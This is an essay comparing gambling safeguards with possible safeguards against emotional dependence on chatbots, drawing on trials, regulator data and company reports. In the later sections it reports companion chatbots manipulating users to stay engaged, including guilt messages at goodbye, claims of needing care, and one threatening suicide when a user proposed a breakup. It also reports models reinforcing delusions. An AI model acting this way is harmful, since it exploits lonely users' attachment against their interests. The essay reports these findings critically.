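Like a time limit across all companies, the register would leave gaps. It could cover the large companies and the app stores, but not a foreign website or a model running on the user's own computer. Most people would not bother to set up such a model, though, and a small obstacle can be enough to stop someone when a craving lasts only half an hour.

Deciding what to block is harder still. A gambler can do without every casino, but someone who wants to stop talking to an AI boyfriend may need ChatGPT for work, and chatbots are built into search engines, phones and office software. A narrower lock might suit them better, such as one that makes ChatGPT refuse romantic role-play and companionship for six months but still help with writing code or planning a trip. The user would choose the lock and be unable to lift it early. The company would have to recognise the blocked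 conversations reliably, even when the user disguises them as fiction. No large chatbot company seems to have tested such a lock.

### When a companion disappears

Losing a chatbot can cause grief that losing access to a slot machine may not. When Replika removed erotic role-play in February 2023, many users described the change as a bereavement. OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025 and restored it for paying customers within days, after protests from people who had grown attached to it. The users who complain publicly are probably the most upset, so these episodes don't show how common such distress is. But participants in the British trial reported some sadness at parting after only a month of short conversations.

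In both episodes the company made the decision, whereas people who exclude themselves choose to leave and may feel relieved. They may also regret it on the first lonely evening. Self-exclusion works for gamblers because they can't cancel it, and they at least stop losing money. For chatbot users, the same rule would prevent them from returning to what they may see as their only friend.

A chatbot company could make leaving easier by letting people save their conversations, have a final one and set an end date a week ahead. China's rules already give users of companion services the right to copy their chat history, and require advance notice when a company closes a service. A short first exclusion of a week or a month would let people see how they cope before committing to a longer one. Users with few other contacts might also need someone to talk to from the first day, which a self-exclusion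 register can't provide.

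## Should safeguards aim at heavy users or at everyone?

The answer depends on how much of the harm falls on heavy users, which nobody appears to have measured for chatbots. In gambling, a modest improvement to the product could prevent more harm in total than a tool for the heaviest players, though the tool might prevent more of the most serious harms. For chatbots, the most promising safeguard for everyone is to change how they reply. In tests, replies have improved a great deal, but no company appears to have shown that its users are better off as a result.

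### The case for each strategy

A safeguard aimed at heavy users can be much stronger than a universal one because it leaves most people alone. A six-month lockout, for example, may be right for a gambler who asks for one, but hardly anyone would accept a rule that locked out every gambler.

A universal safeguard doesn't require the company to identify which users are at risk. It reaches the light user who turns to a chatbot once, in a crisis, and the gambler whose losses look small because he spreads them over four sites. It also makes the company responsible for the product, which *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (Chen and Hiniker, 2026) describes as shifting the burden of prevention from users to platforms. One of its examples is the dating app Bumble, which automatically blurs nude images in private chats, so recipients don't have to see an unwanted picture before they can report it.

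The drawback of safeguards for everyone is that people who were never at risk also get a slower game or a less affectionate chatbot. A change mild enough for everyone to accept may do little for someone in serious trouble.

### A break-even calculation

Suppose a tail-focused tool reaches 30% of the tail and halves the harm those people suffer, while a change to the product cuts everyone's harm by 10%. If the tail bears a share s of all harm, and the people reached are typical of the tail, the tool prevents

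0.3 × 0.5 × s = 0.15s

of the total. The product change prevents 0.10 whatever the value of s. The two are equal when 0.15s = 0.10, which gives s = 2/3.

| Tail's share of harm | Prevented by the tool | Prevented by the product change | Prevented by both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 4% | 10% | 13% |
| 50% | 8% | 10% | 17% |
| 67% | 10% | 10% | 19% |
| 90% | 14% | 10% | 22% |

In Massachusetts, the 1.1% of gamblers with the most symptoms reported 27% of the harms, so the product change would prevent more than twice as much harm there as the tool. In Japan, problem gamblers accounted for 91% of the suicide attempts attributed to gambling, so the tool would prevent more of those attempts than the product change. Both comparisons assume that each measure works equally well against every kind of harm, but a slower slot machine may do less to prevent a suicide than a phone call would.

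The tool reduces the tail's harm by 15%, which is similar to the cautious estimate of how much the Norwegian phone calls reduced gambling.

The break-even point depends heavily on the assumptions. If the tool reached 60% of the tail, it would prevent as much harm as the product change once the tail accounted for a third of all harm. If the product change cut harm by more than 15%, it would prevent more than the tool at its original reach, even if all the harm fell on the tail.

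Even when the two measures remove the same amount of harm, they help different people. Suppose there are 1,000 users and 1,000 points of harm, two-thirds of which fall on the 50 worst-off people. The tool removes about 6.7 points from each of 15 of them and does nothing for the other 35. The product change removes 1.3 points from each of the 50 and a thirtieth of a point from each of the other 950 users. Someone who thinks severe suffering should come first might prefer the tool, although it doesn't help most of the worst-off people.

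### Slot speeds and stake limits

Britain has introduced two sets of universal rules for online slots. Since October 2021, each spin has had to last at least 2.5 seconds. The 2021 rules also banned automatic play, features that speed up the game, and sounds that celebrate a "win" no larger than the stake. In April 2025, the government limited stakes to £5 a spin, and in May it set a lower limit of £2 for players aged 18 to 24.

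The speed limit caps expected hourly losses only when combined with a stake limit. At 2.5 seconds a spin, a player can make 1,440 spins an hour and stake at most £7,200. If a game keeps 5% of stakes on average, the expected loss is at most £360 an hour, or £144 for a young adult.

Most players never stake close to £5. In early 2026, they lost about 3p per spin, which implies an average stake of about 60p if the games keep 5%. The DCMS, the government department then in charge of gambling policy, noted that some games accept stakes of a penny. The £5 limit therefore applies to everyone but mainly affects heavy players, as intended. The Regulatory Policy Committee (2024), which reviews the evidence behind new British regulations, says the limit is meant to reduce how intensely people lose money if they suffer from gambling harm or are at risk of it.

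The 2021 rules seem to have changed how people play. The Gambling Commission's *Assessment of online games design changes* found that play became less intense and long sessions less common. Players did not raise their stakes to compensate, and fewer reported playing several slots at once. The Commission found no evidence that people enjoyed the games less or moved to illegal sites. But players were no better at stopping when they had intended to, and slots revenue kept rising. The Commission could not tell whether problem gambling had fallen, partly because the national health survey had changed its method.

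The effect of the stake limits is less clear so far. The Gambling Commission's *Market overview* (2026) compares January to March 2026 with the same months a year earlier, before the limits. The average loss per session fell from £4.01 to £3.82, and the number of sessions longer than an hour fell by 12%. However, some operators had changed how they measure sessions. If an operator starts to count a ten-minute pause as the end of a session, one long session becomes two short ones and the loss per session falls, even if nobody plays differently.

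Total losses, which don't depend on how operators define a session, rose by 12% to £773 million. The number of active accounts rose by only 6%, so the average loss per account also rose by about 6%. Over the full financial year, players' losses at online casinos grew by 14.8% to £5.7 billion (Tupikova, 2026, *UK Gambling Yield Hit a Record £17.5bn*).

These figures don't prove that the limits failed, because losses might have grown faster without them. The heaviest players may also have lost less even though losses grew overall. The most useful figure would be current losses, across all sites, among people who used to stake more than £5 a spin. The Gambling Commission expects the first findings of an official evaluation by the end of 2026.

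Britain is also extending design rules to gaming machines in physical venues. From June 2027, new machines in Category B, the main regulated category, must have time and loss limits and show players how much they have won or lost overall, as Tupikova (2026) reports in *Gambling Commission Sets Limits for New Gaming Machines From June 2027*. They also can't have "turbo" play or "slam-stop" buttons, which let players stop the reels early. Existing machines are exempt.

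### Changing how a chatbot replies

A chatbot company can make its product flatter users less, encourage them less to form a relationship with it, and respond better to someone in a crisis. Encouraging relationships less would probably reduce attachment, since warm chatbots produced more attachment than cold ones in the British trial.

OpenAI reported that after its October 2025 update, GPT-5 gave 65% to 80% fewer responses that fell short of the company's own guidelines in sensitive conversations.

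| | Fewer poor responses in live use | Fewer poor responses, as judged by clinicians | Score on automated tests, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and other severe symptoms | 65% | 39% | 27% → 92% |
| Self-harm and suicide | 65% | 52% | 77% → 91% |
| Emotional reliance | about 80% | 42% | 50% → 97% |

The clinicians compared the new model with the older GPT-4o, while the other two columns compare it with the August version of GPT-5. All three methods have weaknesses. The clinicians agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time. Language models graded the automated tests, which used deliberately difficult conversations. The live figures depend on detecting rare conversations. OpenAI did not say how common poor responses had been, so a 65% reduction could mean a fall from 10% to 3.5% or from 1% to 0.35%.

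Fewer poor responses don't necessarily mean less harm. A 65% reduction in poor responses would match the 10% cut in harm in the break-even calculation if those responses had caused about 15% of all harm and the harm from them fell in proportion to their number. This seems plausible, but OpenAI has not published data on users' wellbeing before and after the update.

Independent tests also suggest that replies have improved. In August 2026, Transluce, an AI research organisation, published results from more than 50,000 simulated conversations between people in crisis and 77 model versions from several companies. The newest models reinforced delusions or mania in about 2% to 36% of these conversations, compared with 69% to 82% for GPT-4o and two other older models. Transluce could test the older models only through the service for software developers, so those models may have behaved differently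 in the apps most people used.

Some of the remaining failures are hard to fix without affecting people who are in no danger. Transluce found that recent models would still help with creative writing about suicide when details suggested the user was writing about their own death. Refusing all requests for creative writing about suicide would also deny help to novelists.

An update can also make replies worse for everyone at once. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) reports tests in which simulated users tried to provoke unsafe replies about self-harm. In August, 9.9% of replies from GPT-5.6 Sol, a new model for paying ChatGPT users, broke OpenAI's policies, up from 3.3% for the model it replaced. OpenAI released it after finding no such increase in experiments with real users. The following month, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reported significant gains in conversations where signs of danger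 appear gradually. It also says the model should not encourage exclusive or dependency-forming relationships with users of any age.

A regulator could require companies to repeat tests like these before every release, much as the Gambling Commission sets a minimum time for each spin. The tests would be more useful if companies also followed a random sample of users and checked whether safer replies led to less distress.

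### Who profits from heavy use?

Gambling operators earn most of their money from a small share of customers. In a House of Commons debate published by Parallel Parliament (2025), a speaker cited a Lords committee's finding that 60% of the industry's profits came from the 5% of customers who were problem gamblers or at risk. This is close to the 67% of revenue that came from the 5% of British accounts with the highest stakes, though the two groups are not the same.

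Effective safeguards reduce gambling operators' revenue, whether they target heavy users or everyone. The top 5% of customers supply 67% of revenue, so a tool that halved the losses of 30% of them would reduce revenue by about 10%. A product change that cut everyone's losses by 10% would reduce revenue by the same amount. But the tool would prevent less harm than the product change unless the top 5% also bear two-thirds of the harm.

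Operators would find it hard to replace that money. Vixio's *UK Study Affirms Online Gambling Dependence On High-Rollers* (2024) summarises Forrest and McHale's reasons. Light customers spend too little to make up the difference, and advertising more to them could attract regulators' attention. Operators also can't easily persuade customers to buy more expensive products, as alcohol companies do, because gambling products are too similar.

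A chatbot company that charges a flat fee can lose money on its heaviest users. Character.AI offers basic chat free and earns most of its revenue from a $9.99 monthly subscription, according to the investment research site Sacra. If each reply cost the company a tenth of a cent, a subscriber who received 300 replies a month would cost it 30 cents. One who received 15,000 would cost it $15, more than the subscription brings in, so the company would save money if that subscriber cut back.

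But it would still lose $9.99 a month if the first one cancelled. A flat fee therefore gives a company little reason to encourage long hours but a strong reason to keep people attached. Companion apps lose many customers over time, and *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025) describes manipulative messages, including some sent when a user says goodbye, as a way to keep people engaged.

Advertising makes heavy use profitable because every extra conversation is a chance to show another ad. Users may also like it. *Optimizing Monetization Strategies for Generative AI Firms* (2026) found that people preferred a service with ads as a compromise between a free one and a paid subscription.

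*Playing Games with My Heart* (Rauh, Blankvoort and colleagues, 2026) examined five popular companion apps and found that one, HiWaifu, played a full-screen video ad every time the user opened a chat. These ads reward the company for frequent short visits, the pattern that Milton and colleagues associated with feeling dependent.

All five apps also sold their own virtual currency, which users could spend on gifts for a character or better images, for example. One app, Linky, had slot-machine mini-games and let users pay for random draws of rare cards. Such purchases have no natural limit, so heavy users could become the most profitable, as in gambling. Rauh and colleagues tested each app only briefly with new accounts, so they could see what the apps offer but not how much people spend.

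No companion app appears to have published what share of its revenue comes from its top spenders. The closest figure is from BusinessGhana's *AI companion apps on track*, which reports that the top 10% of companion apps take 89% of the category's revenue, but this measures how revenue is divided among apps, not users. By July 2025, people had spent $221 million on companion apps and downloaded them 220 million times, or about $1 per download.

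If a few users supplied most of a chatbot app's revenue, that would be weaker evidence of harm than it is in gambling. If 3% of users pay $9.99 a month and everyone else pays nothing, they supply all the revenue, but each spends at most $120 a year. Evidence of people spending hundreds of dollars a month on virtual currency would be more worrying.

Companies may also want heavy users for reasons other than immediate profit. Investors may value a product that people use for hours, and a company that makes its chatbot less affectionate may lose customers to a rival. A rule that applied to every company would reduce that risk, because no company would have to change before its rivals did.

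### Would strict rules drive people to worse providers?

The gambling industry argues that strict limits send customers to illegal sites, and its trade body warns that the illegal market is growing. A critic of the planned financial checks said they would expose people to a far greater risk of harm, in a speech published on Nick Herbert's website as *Minister agrees to meet Peers after renewed concerns about affordability checks*. SBC News (2026) reports that parliamentary groups that favour reform accept that illegal sites are a threat, but say tackling them should not distract from problems in the licensed market.

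Displacement can cancel out a safeguard's benefit, because users may move to another provider. Suppose a third of the people reached by the invented tool did so and suffered as much harm as before. The tool would then reduce the tail's harm by 10% instead of 15%, and would match the product change only if the tail bore all the harm. If the new provider were more dangerous, the reduction would be even smaller.

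*UKGC Study* (2026), a Gambling Commission study of bank payments, found that 91% of people who repeatedly paid illegal gambling sites also used licensed operators, and 45% were problem gamblers by their PGSI scores. Illegal sites therefore seem to attract many of the people whom safeguards most need to reach. Because most of them also use licensed sites, licensed operators can still see some of their gambling and offer help. The figures don't show whether limits drove them to illegal sites or whether they would have gone anyway.

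The evidence that players move elsewhere also differs between safeguards. The Dutch regulator suspects that some players moved to illegal sites after it introduced deposit limits, whereas the Gambling Commission saw no such move after it slowed down slots. Players may be less likely to leave over a slightly slower game than over a limit that stops them depositing more money.

The same is probably true of chatbots. If a companion app stops someone after two hours, they know at once and can open another app. Rauh and colleagues cite a count of 337 active companion apps in July 2025, up from 16 in 2022. Users may not notice if a chatbot becomes slightly less flattering, but larger changes are harder to hide, as OpenAI found when it withdrew GPT-4o. Companies could make such changes gradually and check whether emotionally attached users leave more often than others.

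### Does talk of a vulnerable few shift the blame?

People in public health often object that focusing on a vulnerable few shifts responsibility from the company to its customers. If a company says that 99% of its users are fine, the other 1% can look like people with a personal defect, and the obvious remedy is to treat or exclude them without changing the product.

Some of what looks like personal vulnerability comes from the product, as the British trial of warm and cold chatbots showed. Chen and Hiniker interviewed 16 young adults who were or had been in romantic relationships with AI companions, 13 of whom also shared chat excerpts. The companions coaxed people into talking longer and claimed to need their care. One threatened suicide when the user suggested breaking up. The study is too small to show how common such behaviour is, and some participants had posted publicly about their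 experiences. Still, telling the user to set a time limit would be a poor response to such a threat.

The objection is a good reason to fix the product first, but not to withhold help from individuals. Someone who has lost their savings needs more than a slower game, and someone with a delusion may need a doctor even if the chatbot has stopped agreeing with them. A safeguard aimed at heavy users also doesn't have to blame anyone, since the Norwegian callers let people decide whether to cut back.

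A regulator can accept that revenue depends on a few people and still choose a policy aimed at everyone. The House of Lords Liaison Committee's *Gambling Harm* (2026) found that the industry relies particularly on a small proportion of high-spending customers, yet concluded that the most effective policy would be a ban on all gambling advertising, which the committee expected to shrink the industry.
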